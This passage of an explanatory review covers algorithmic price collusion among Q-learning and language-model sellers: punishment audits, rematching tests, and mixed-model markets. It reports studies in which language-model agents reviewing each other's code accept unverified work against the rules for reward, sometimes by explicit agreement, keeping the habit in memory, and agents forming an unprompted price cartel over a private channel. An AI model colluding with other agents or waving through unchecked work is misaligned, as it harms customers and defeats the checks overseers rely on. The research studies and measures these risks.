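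The optimiser's own regret is large. The learner charges almost 1, so a constant price just below that would have earned the optimiser almost 1 a round instead of 0.37. But if the optimiser had charged that price, the learner would soon have followed it down, so the optimiser could never have made the gain that its regret measures.

The theorem also covers optimisers that don't use this lottery. Prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price whenever any no-regret learner faces an optimiser that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. If the learner also has no swap regret, the optimiser can use a fixed lottery that leaves neither seller able to gain by switching to any other algorithm. The result extends to logit demand when customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

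The result from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues depends on the two sellers being different. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that the result guarantees low regret for only one seller, and that supracompetitive prices cannot last if neither has swap regret. The same learner can therefore end up with competitive or near-monopoly prices, depending on its rival.

### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

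Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested which explanation fits the market of Calvano and colleagues. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million rounds each, then froze the policies and used them for every test. The average price index was 0.67.

The forced deviation had the same effect as in 2020. After one agent's price was cut for one round, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, on average by 0.30 from a starting level of 1.775. In 98 percent of pairs, both prices returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average.

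They then forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level for a round. This gains the rival customers, so even a rival that punishes undercutting has no obvious reason to retaliate. In 960 pairs the rival nevertheless cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported price wars after price rises.

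The return to high prices is also less informative than it looks. With both policies frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually either stay constant or repeat in a cycle. Either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 pairs of policies, or 89 percent, every state led to the same attractor, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. To see how much of this was due to training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random values.

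| Frozen pairs in the audit | Trained sellers | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Tables without training returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time, so a return alone is weak evidence that a seller has learned to cooperate again after a rival cheats. Training did make the return faster, more reliable and more likely to end at a high price.

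The single attractor, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard as the pivotal result against punishment, is weaker evidence than they suggest. In the third equilibrium of den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, both sellers charge the Nash price once after any mismatch and then return to the monopoly price. All four states lead to the same attractor, yet undercutting is punished and unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues had reported in 2020 that every state led back to the long-run prices in 92 percent of their sessions, and they saw this as evidence that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

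### Why a one-round cut fails and a longer plan pays

A threat works only if it makes cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated Calvano and colleagues' calculation and found that the one-round price cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. The cheater gained 0.035 in the first round on average and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit during the price war.

They then calculated the best plan against each frozen rival, letting the cheat choose its price again in every later round. On average across all sellers, this plan earned 17.5 percent more than carrying on as before. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

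The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of cheating. In the one-round test, the seller cuts its price once and then returns to its learned policy, which takes it through the price war and back to the old price. A seller following the best plan never has to return to that policy, so it can steer towards states where the rival's table has barely been trained and happens to contain a high price.

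As a made-up example, suppose the rival charges 1.925 whenever it charged 1.925 and the cheating firm charged 1.66 in the previous round. Suppose also that reaching this state takes five rounds of price war, in which the cheating firm earns 0.25 a round. It can then charge 1.66 forever and earn 0.412 a round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole plan is worth 7.51, which is 17 percent more than the 6.44 from staying at 1.78, even though the first five rounds look like a punishment that works.

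This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that sellers lost only 0.2 percent by not playing a best reply and concluded that even a very smart opponent could do little to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that figure measures only the gain from changing one price on the usual path and then following the learned policy. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper is ambiguous, because it describes a comparison with best replies but also describes solving a system of linear equations, which would require the seller's later choices to be fixed.

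Checking single changes to a policy can prove it optimal only if the check covers every state the seller could reach. Calvano and colleagues put the loss at 1.8 percent over all states, including those off the path, and a seller can make such gains repeatedly by staying off the path.

Training also explains part of the difference. The audit used a fixed number of rounds and reset the market every 10,000 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained until policies stabilised. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the one-round price cut was unprofitable in all five, so the contrast with the best plan remained.

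### Whether the collusion is genuine

den Boer and colleagues had already argued that the forced deviation proves too little. Their counterexample again uses two prices, monopoly and Nash. Seller 1 always charges the monopoly price, except after a round in which it undercut seller 2. Seller 2 also charges the monopoly price unless seller 1 has just undercut it. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both charge the Nash price in the next round and then return to the monopoly price, and seller 1 has lost money for any discount factor above 0.27. This is exactly the pattern that Calvano and colleagues call punishment.

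But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts. Seller 2 could therefore charge the Nash price in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337, so the pair is not in equilibrium. A tester who forced a price cut only on seller 1 would miss this. A high profit index doesn't show that threats keep prices up either, since two sellers who charge the monopoly price whatever happens have an index of 1 without any threat.

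In the version published in *Management Science*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning often fails to meet the conditions for a practical cartel risk. Besides their objections about time and synchronisation, they report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to keep using it, whatever its rival did. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to run an ordinary cartel or program them to collude.

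Punishing a price rise is odd, but Epivent and Lambin themselves accept that it is "admissible in equilibrium", because a rule may respond to every departure from the usual prices. Those who consider the collusion genuine can also point out that prices fall further after a small forced cut, and that sellers without memory or patience earn near-competitive profits. Threats require memory and patience, whereas stale estimates alone would not obviously make profits depend on them.

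These replies make it likely that retaliation plays some part in keeping prices up. They do not support the stronger claim that the sellers have learned to deter cheating in general, because the audit found profitable ways to cheat against almost every seller. How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Another Q-learner that has stopped exploring will not find a plan that involves several unprofitable rounds, but a rival firm that could study the frozen policy might.

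Different mechanisms can also operate in the same market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated trading programs that earned supracompetitive profits in two ways, one of them a price-based trigger strategy. According to The Decoder, in stable markets the programs enforced cautious trading much as a cartel would, while in volatile markets a learning bias gradually led them to adopt similar strategies, which were also profitable.

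### The same price with and without a threat

A tester therefore can't tell from a high price alone whether the agents are using threats. If an agent is, the tester may be able to discover this by examining it alone, for example with a scripted rival that cuts its price in various ways. Such a test would miss spontaneous coupling. Against a player with fixed behaviour, each of Banchio and Mantegazza's programs would learn the best reply and keep its two dollars. They cooperate only when two of them learn together. A no-regret seller would also pass if its scripted rival charged the competitive price, but the same algorithm would charge close to the monopoly price against the lottery. The audit's frozen Q-learners also lost most of their extra price when they met partners they had not trained with.

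## Whether collusion belongs to the agent or to the pair

A pair of Q-learners could arrive at a high price in two ways. Each seller may have learned a strategy that works with many rivals, as a trigger seller holds the monopoly price with any rival that doesn't undercut it. Or the two may have learned a convention, a set of responses that work only with each other. For example, two friends whose phone calls keep dropping may settle on the rule that whoever dialled calls back, while two other friends settle on the opposite rule. Both rules work, but if the friends swap partners, the two people in a new pair may both wait or both dial.

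Rematching, which pairs an agent with a partner it has not trained or played with before, can distinguish a collusive strategy that each agent has from a convention specific to the original pair. Prices should stay high after rematching if each agent has a collusive strategy, and collapse if they depended on a convention. A tester who examines one agent alone might discover a strategy, but can observe a convention only when the right partner is present.

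### Overfitting to a partner

Computer scientists had met this problem in other games. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on simple video games, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then made agents from different runs play together. Researchers now call this kind of test cross-play. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ the average reward of agents that did not, the proportional loss from changing partners is

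$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a game of laser tag on a small map, agents' average reward fell 34 percent, from 30.44 to 20.03, when they played with new partners, even though those partners had trained under identical conditions. On two larger maps, where each agent saw less of what was happening, the average reward fell 63 and 72 percent. In a game about collecting apples, it fell only 0.3 percent, presumably because that game requires no coordination.

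This is a form of overfitting. An agent trains on the situations its own partner tends to create, and a new partner creates different ones. The problem depends on how the agents train. When Lanctot and colleagues trained each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner, the losses in laser tag fell to between 5.5 and 15 percent.

Pricing looks more like laser tag than like collecting apples, because many prices can be in equilibrium, and at each one sellers can respond to a price cut and then return to the old price in many ways.

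### New partners for trained sellers

Calvano and colleagues expected sellers to have trouble coordinating with new partners, because different pairs may learn to coordinate in different ways. A program that has learned Go by playing itself, by contrast, can use almost everything it learned against a new opponent. They gave new partners to sellers whose policies had settled, and switched off exploration while leaving the update rule on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quite quickly to somewhat below its original level. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

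The sellers in this experiment were relearning from the first round, so it doesn't show what a trained policy does without further learning. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* tested this by switching learning off after training. Its pairs of Q-learners, trained at eight cost levels, had an average profit index between 0.70 and 0.87. The study then paired frozen sellers from runs that differed only in the random seed. These new pairs earned about the Nash profit on average, even when they played until their prices settled. If the new rival also had a different cost, the index was on average 72 percent lower than in training, and most of what remained went to the seller with the lower cost.

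When the researchers turned the update rule back on, the profit index became fairly high again, but they consider the time this took too long for a real market.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* found one kind of seller whose prices stayed high when it was paired with a new rival. These sellers could see only their own last price, not their rival's. At the higher cost levels, they still reached a high profit index in training, and the index was almost the same with a new rival. The paper concludes that competing firms could make collusion robust by coordinating on the design of their algorithms, and that policymakers should look at this coordination.

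The high prices persist against new rivals because a frozen seller that sees only its own last price goes through the same sequence of prices whoever it faces. Such a seller also cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, so its high price is not collusion in the strict sense. The price is still a property of the agent alone, and a tester could find it with any scripted rival. When these sellers kept learning against new rivals, their profits fell.

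### Nine scripted opponents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with the 1,024 pairs from their audit of punishment. From experimental economics, they borrowed the distinction between "partner" designs, in which people play a game repeatedly with the same person, and "stranger" designs, in which they keep meeting new people. They matched frozen sellers from different pairs 2,000 times and ran each match from all 225 starting states.

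The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a drop in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. In 7.4 percent of the matches, the average price was below the Nash price. If both sellers charged 1.53, their profit index would be roughly 0.2, the same level at which the rematched sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study started before they relearned.

Sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better, with a price index of 0.138. Suppose that in two different pairs both sellers always charged 1.78. If one seller from each pair met at that price, they would stay there, because both tables give 1.78 as the best reply to it. From other starting prices, new pairs usually failed to return to the high price, whereas the original partners shared a way of getting back to it. A tester who started every match at the old price would miss this failure.

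In the test most relevant to isolated evaluation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put each of the same 2,048 frozen sellers against nine scripted opponents. The average price index was 0.155, which corresponds to a price of about 1.54. The index ranged from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. None of the nine opponents brought the price back to the 1.78 that these sellers charged with their training partners. A tester with only these results would have called the sellers nearly competitive.

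The sellers might even have seemed unlikely to collude. In a separate test, the scripted opponent followed the trigger strategy and play started at a high price, so a seller could have kept that price by not undercutting. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the sellers undercut the opponent anyway and never returned to cooperation.

The scripted test correctly forecasts a price near the competitive level if a firm trains its program in a simulator, freezes it and releases it into a market of rivals it has not trained with. The forecast fails if the program faces its training partner, or if it continues to learn and acquires a new partner. A tester could in principle catch the first failure by including a copy of the training partner among the scripted opponents, but the second depends on what happens after the test.

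### Learning after release

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* says relearning took roughly 40,000 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, and notes that Amazon's pricing tool updates prices every 15 minutes. At that rate, 40,000 rounds would take nearly 14 months. A firm might lose patience, or a competitor might change its program, before the high prices came back.

Collusion can return sooner if firms choose their programs with new rivals in mind. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and grouped them by how well they did with their training partner and how well they held up against the best possible reply. Each firm chose a group and a learning rate, and its program then played 10,000 rounds, about three months, against a program it had not trained with. When both firms had the same costs, the profit index reached about 0.70 in one equilibrium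 of the firms' choices and about 0.50 in another.

It is unclear how much of this the trained policies contributed. Two policies with random values and a fast learning rate reached an index of about 0.65 when paired with each other. The researchers had rescaled the values in every table so that the highest value matched the profits of a collusive outcome. High starting values make a seller try one price after another, so they could push a pair towards high prices even if neither seller had learned to cooperate. The index was lower when the starting values were lower.

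This affects how to read the quick recovery reported in 2020, which Calvano and colleagues took as a sign that training before release may not be useless. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that nothing in the policies carries over to relearning. The recovery might be quick because the tables already contain high values, which would help with any partner. The distinction matters little to customers, because the high prices return either way.

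Cost differences were a bigger obstacle. With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion did not persist, because the cheaper producer did better by choosing a competitive policy and barely adapting it. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations had coordinated despite a larger cost difference, but they had trained together and could not choose another program.

Replacing a seller's rival works against collusion by frozen Q-learners, but only temporarily if they keep learning. A test on the day of release has the same limitation, because the agent's policy will change as it learns in the market.

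### An experiment on who meets whom

Rematching trained sellers doesn't show whether training with a single partner raised their prices, because nearly all the sellers in these studies had trained with just one. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomised whether sellers trained with a single partner. They registered their hypotheses, analysis and a frozen copy of the code in September 2026, before the first run that would count towards the results.

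Each run had four sellers and sixteen two-seller markets running side by side for 8,000 rounds. In half of the runs, every seller kept the same partner throughout, while in the other half the program reshuffled the pairs at random about every 50 rounds. The experiment also varied whether sellers could see their rivals' prices and whether they could exchange short messages. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the price.

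Arslan and colleagues froze the policies at eight points in training, let prices settle and measured profits. Keeping the same partner raised the profit index by an average of 0.27 across those points (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). This was their main registered test, and the difference was positive in all twenty comparisons.

| What sellers could see and send | Profit index, same partner | Profit index, changing partners |
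|---|---|---|
| Rival's price visible, no messages | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rival's price visible, messages | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Rival's price hidden, no messages | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Rival's price hidden, messages | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Random pricing would give an index of 0.38 in this market, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the levels.

In the third row, sellers had no way of knowing about a price cut and so could not retaliate, but a stable partner still raised profits. Most of these prices were not in equilibrium, since a seller with a stable partner could usually have cut its price and earned more at once without meeting a response. At the last measurement, the gap between stable and changing partners had grown to 0.52 where prices were hidden, while it was 0.15 where they were visible, with an interval that included zero. When the seller's table was run for a million rounds, the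 gaps were 0.59 with hidden prices and 0.08 with visible ones. With visible prices, a stable partner therefore seems mainly to speed up the rise in profits.

This comparison of hidden and visible prices was not in the registered plan, so it deserves less confidence than the overall effect. Hiding the rival's price also makes the table smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

Further experiments were exploratory. A Q-learner without the language model showed the effect in all 25 additional sets of runs. In a smaller comparison, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 relative to constant reshuffling, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05. This suggests the number of rivals matters more than how long each pairing lasts.

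Arslan and colleagues think spontaneous coupling may be responsible, since it needs learners that keep meeting. As that account predicts, a stable partner did not raise prices among learners that update the values of all their prices at once. But only about half of the predictions the team wrote down in advance came out in the right direction. Another possible explanation is that a seller with several rivals learns the best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive.

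In a registered test, they also swapped the partners of frozen sellers. Sellers that had kept one partner lost 0.18 on the profit index when paired with a new one. The loss was 0.33 where rivals' prices were visible and only 0.02 where they were hidden, because a frozen seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot respond differently to a new rival. So when prices are hidden, the high price arises from the pair's interaction but is afterwards a property of each seller. A scripted test of the finished seller would detect it, but a test of the same program before it had interacted with its partner would not.

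The swap doesn't prove that sellers adapt to a particular partner, because some of the loss may come from meeting any stranger. When the researchers matched plain Q-learners with strangers, those that had trained with changing partners lost 0.18 and those that had trained with a stable partner lost 0.28, a difference within the margin of error.

The operator of an online marketplace may decide which sellers meet, so the prices a learning program reaches can depend on a decision its owner doesn't control. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that reshuffling sellers isn't a proven remedy, especially since its effect fades with long training where prices are visible, as they usually are in online shops.

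### Language models whose behaviour outlasts the partner

In another exploratory part of the experiment, language models set the prices without any training for the task, using a prompt that contained their own history. When the prompt left out the rival's price, a stable partner raised the profit index by 0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 0.55 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Models from two other families, Mistral and OLMo, charged high prices whether or not their partners changed.

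Such models can pick up habits after release without retraining, because text from earlier rounds stays in their memory. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a habit formed this way survives a change of partner.

Each of the two agents checked a piece of code for bugs, rather than setting a price, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log, but the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and a message could hold only 200. Rejecting was therefore the only verdict that followed the rules, but accepting usually earned more reward. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. The agents could talk, and in 9 of the 45 pairs the collusion began with an explicit agreement, so this is not tacit collusion as economists use the term.

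For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then continued each history under several conditions. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact.

| After the replacement | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
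| Reward stopped: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced: collusion returns | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reward continues, both replaced: collusion returns | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the newcomer always rejected, so the pair never colluded, but the remaining agent kept accepting work it had not verified. GPT-6-Luna still did so at a rate of 73 percent when told that its partner was new. With the reward, collusion often returned within five episodes, and for two of the three models it returned more often than it arose between two fresh agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model.

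The contrast with Q-learners probably comes from what each kind of agent stores. A Q-table stores a value for each price after each exact pair of earlier prices, and playing against a stranger soon produces pairs the Q-learner has hardly encountered. The language model's memory contains a more general lesson, that a summary is good enough evidence, which applies whoever sends the summary. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, collusion ended in every history. Collusion often continued when only part of the memory was deleted, such as the agents' private notes or the reasons for their verdicts.

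A test of one agent can therefore work here if it includes the agent's memory. A fresh copy of any of the three models would have passed, since fresh agents without a reward never accepted unverified work. The same model with its history would have failed even with a partner that followed the rules, as the newcomer did. If an agent keeps its memory after release, the results of testing the original model soon no longer apply to it.

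These rates may overstate how persistent the habit is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes and followed most of them for only five more. The agents also kept complete transcripts, and agents that store only summaries may behave differently. It is also unknown whether a habit of charging high prices would carry over in the same way. Cahyono tried two market games with GPT-6-Luna, but fresh agents did not start from competitive prices, so there was no way to tell a surviving habit from what a new agent would have done anyway.

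## Language models as sellers, in uniform and mixed markets

A language model needs no training in the market. A firm can write it a paragraph of instructions and have it set prices the same day. In the experiments, its prices often settle within a few dozen rounds, whereas a Q-learner needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices.

### How a language-model seller works

Each seller is a series of separate calls to a model. In every round, a script sends the model a prompt and reads the price from its reply. The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to contain all the market information the model is meant to use.

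Several later studies copy or shorten the prompt from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The prompt opens with an instruction to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then lists the unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, the model's own sales and profits, and the "plans and insights" that the model wrote in the previous round. It ends with instructions for the model to explain its reasoning, write new plans and insights, and name a price. It omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a computer program.

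Nothing in this procedure changes the model itself, and the written plan is the seller's only record of anything more than 100 rounds old.

### GPT-4 against itself

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 sellers compete for 300 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. They ran two versions of the opening instruction 21 times each. In both, they asked the model for long-run profit and encouraged it to explore different prices. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

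Both versions of the instruction led to prices above the Nash price. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The hint about lower prices in the second version added no new information, since sellers given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the model acted on.

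To test whether the written plans influence the price, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for the price again. This test would be impossible with human subjects. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influence the price, though by small amounts. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mention a price war.

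Fish and colleagues also measured how closely each seller followed its rival's price. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower under the first instruction and 0.2 cents lower under the second. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment, especially since prices also took several rounds to recover.

This punishment is very mild. Suppose a seller permanently cut its price from the monopoly level of 1.925 to 1.66. If the estimates for the first instruction held for such a large cut, the rival would eventually lower its price by only about 0.05, and the seller would keep earning about 0.39 a round instead of 0.337. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, so a forced deviation might provoke a stronger response. But the evidence so far suggests that GPT-4's prices stay high more because it avoids undercutting than because undercutting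 would be unprofitable.

### Other models and other wordings

According to Fish and colleagues, the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning, with random shocks to demand, and when the two sellers use different pricing agents. Other researchers have found lower prices. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. With the first instruction, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the Nash price. Garra thus replicated the effect of the wording, but not the finding that both wordings lead to supracompetitive prices.

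Further training can also change the prices a model sets. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on solved examples of simple economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They had the models set prices in a two-seller market. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the "moral" version charged the least, though still more than the Nash price. With a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the Nash price and the moral version charged much less than that. Neither version was trained on the pricing game.

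### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had formed a cartel with explicitly agreed minimum prices, although nobody had told them to form one.

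The first version shows how readily agents will make an agreement when they can talk. In another version, Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, but the agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone are weak evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition, and the same study found that copies of one model often make the same choice independently. Showing tacit collusion would require a benchmark price, and Anthropic does not report how far prices rose above the competitive level or how many runs it made.

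### Four models in eleven markets

The sellers in these experiments usually all ran the same model. Real competitors may buy pricing tools from different vendors, who build on different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee compared uniform markets, in which every seller runs the same model, with mixed markets, in which sellers run different ones.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was set to the minimum. There were eleven markets, each with four sellers. In four markets all the sellers ran the same model, in six two sellers ran one model and two ran another, and in one each seller ran a different model. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds of each run. The prompt was a shortened form of the first instruction from Fish and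 colleagues, with 20 rounds of history, and the sellers could not communicate.

In a four-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.33, cheating pays well: if three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth charges 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08. The uniform markets nevertheless ended very differently:

| All four sellers run | Profit index (95% interval) | Average price | Price index | Runs with stable prices |
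|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 1.91 | 0.80 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.87) | 2.29 | 1.33 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 2.62 | 1.78 | 0 of 20 |

GPT's customers paid the most, although its average profit index of −0.15 makes it look like the most competitive model. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. If all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93 percent of customers buy nothing and each seller earns 0.034 a round, less than half the Nash profit of 0.082, which gives a profit index of −0.40. The index turns negative once the common price exceeds about 2.71. Of the other six GPT runs, two ended below cost and four were close to monopoly profit.

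Lee traces the drift to the GPT sellers' written plans, which included no profit calculations. The plans amounted to a rule to stay near the other sellers and adjust when the gap grew too large. With four sellers following that rule, the market followed whichever seller had moved last.

Gemini had a milder form of the same problem. In four of its runs, prices stayed far above the monopoly price because, according to Lee, sellers never left their opening price of 3.00. These runs explain why Gemini's average price is above the monopoly price while its median profit index is 0.87.

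### Predicting a mixed market from uniform ones

Suppose a tester has seen only the four uniform markets and has to forecast a mixed one. The simplest forecast is the average. Gemini and Claude score 0.72 and 0.79 by themselves, so a market with two sellers of each should score about 0.76. For all four models together, the forecast is

$$\frac{0.72+0.79+0.24-0.15}{4}=0.40 .$$

The observed values were 0.92 and 0.02. Lee made the same comparison for every mixed market:

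| Mixed market | Forecast profit index | Observed | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | +0.16 (0.05 to 0.27) | 0.035 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | +0.25 (0.05 to 0.43) | 0.049 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.03) | 0.131 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | +0.06 (−0.25 to 0.35) | 0.740 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.36 (−0.76 to 0.01) | 0.091 |
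| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 (−0.55 to 0.22) | 0.437 |
| All four models | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.38 (−0.71 to −0.11) | 0.017 |

Across the seven markets, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.8 with the observed values, so a tester could have used them to guess roughly which mixtures would be most profitable. But they miss by 0.22 on average. About half of this could be chance, because with 20 runs per market, sampling error alone would produce an average miss of roughly 0.1.

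No single difference is secure either. Seven comparisons have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if averaging works perfectly, and none of the seven remains significant on Lee's main test after correcting for this. On a second test, which ranks individual runs instead of comparing averages, Lee reports a corrected p-value of 0.049 for the four-model market. Gemini with Claude should also remain significant after correction, since its uncorrected p-value on that test is 0.003.

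Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. The four-model market fell short of the forecast by nearly the same amount in both, 0.39 and 0.37. For Gemini with GPT, the difference was −0.30 in the first batch and +0.43 in the second, so that result is weak evidence.

The four-model market is therefore the best evidence that averaging fails, followed by the market with Gemini and Claude. Half of the four-model runs ended near the Nash price, although the models were the same as in the uniform markets and only their competitors differed. Across all mixed markets, the average profit index was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the uniform ones, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The effect of mixing models on prices depends on which models are mixed, and mixing does not reliably raise or lower them.

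The same model's profits also varied widely depending on its competitors. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of 0.24 among themselves, 0.87 with Gemini and 0.12 in the four-model market. Claude sellers had 0.79 among themselves, 0.95 with Gemini and 0.27 with DeepSeek. These figures suggest that collusion depends on both the model and its competitors, whereas Lee concludes from the uniform markets that it is a property of the model.

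### Where prices start and when they stop moving

Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. DeepSeek's opening prices averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87, and both varied widely. Prices in most markets then fell for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of rounds and Claude in 3 percent, so the price level a market had reached by then tended to last.

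Lee uses this to explain the table above. Gemini starts with the highest price and still has the highest after its cuts, so it holds up prices in the market. Claude starts lower and follows its rivals down, and DeepSeek pulls it down further by responding to 63 percent of new undercuts in the early rounds by cutting its own price. In the four-model market, however, a single Gemini seller cannot hold the price up against three others.

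The explanation is plausible but untested, because Lee did not vary the opening prices. An experimenter could force Gemini to open at 2.50 and see whether its markets still ended at high prices. Opening prices cannot fully explain the results, since DeepSeek opens higher than Claude on average but ends much lower among its own copies.

Near-monopoly prices in these markets seem to last because few sellers try a large price cut, as with the Q-learners that had stopped exploring. Retaliation is probably too rare to deter anyone. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller by a cent or more, the seller lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18 percent. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which used a different test, a Q-learner lowered its price in the next round in 99 percent of pairs after a forced cut.

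The seller who holds the price up therefore earns less than those who follow. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Each round, that six-cent difference shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller equal to about a quarter of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

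GPT sellers also made prices less stable. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without a GPT seller and in 11 of the 100 runs with at least one. Two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle prices in a market with Gemini, although prices in all-Gemini markets settled in 19 of 20 runs. A tester who had seen only the all-Gemini markets would have had no reason to expect this.

These results come from one prompt and four cheap models that did almost no reasoning. A larger model might calculate that undercutting is profitable, or that a price of 3.00 loses money. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as providers replace them. The finding that different models can play different roles in a market is more likely to last than any particular model's role.

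Another study of mixing is consistent with the pooled result. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had pairs of models choose quantities instead of prices. They tested three uniform and three mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the uniform ones.

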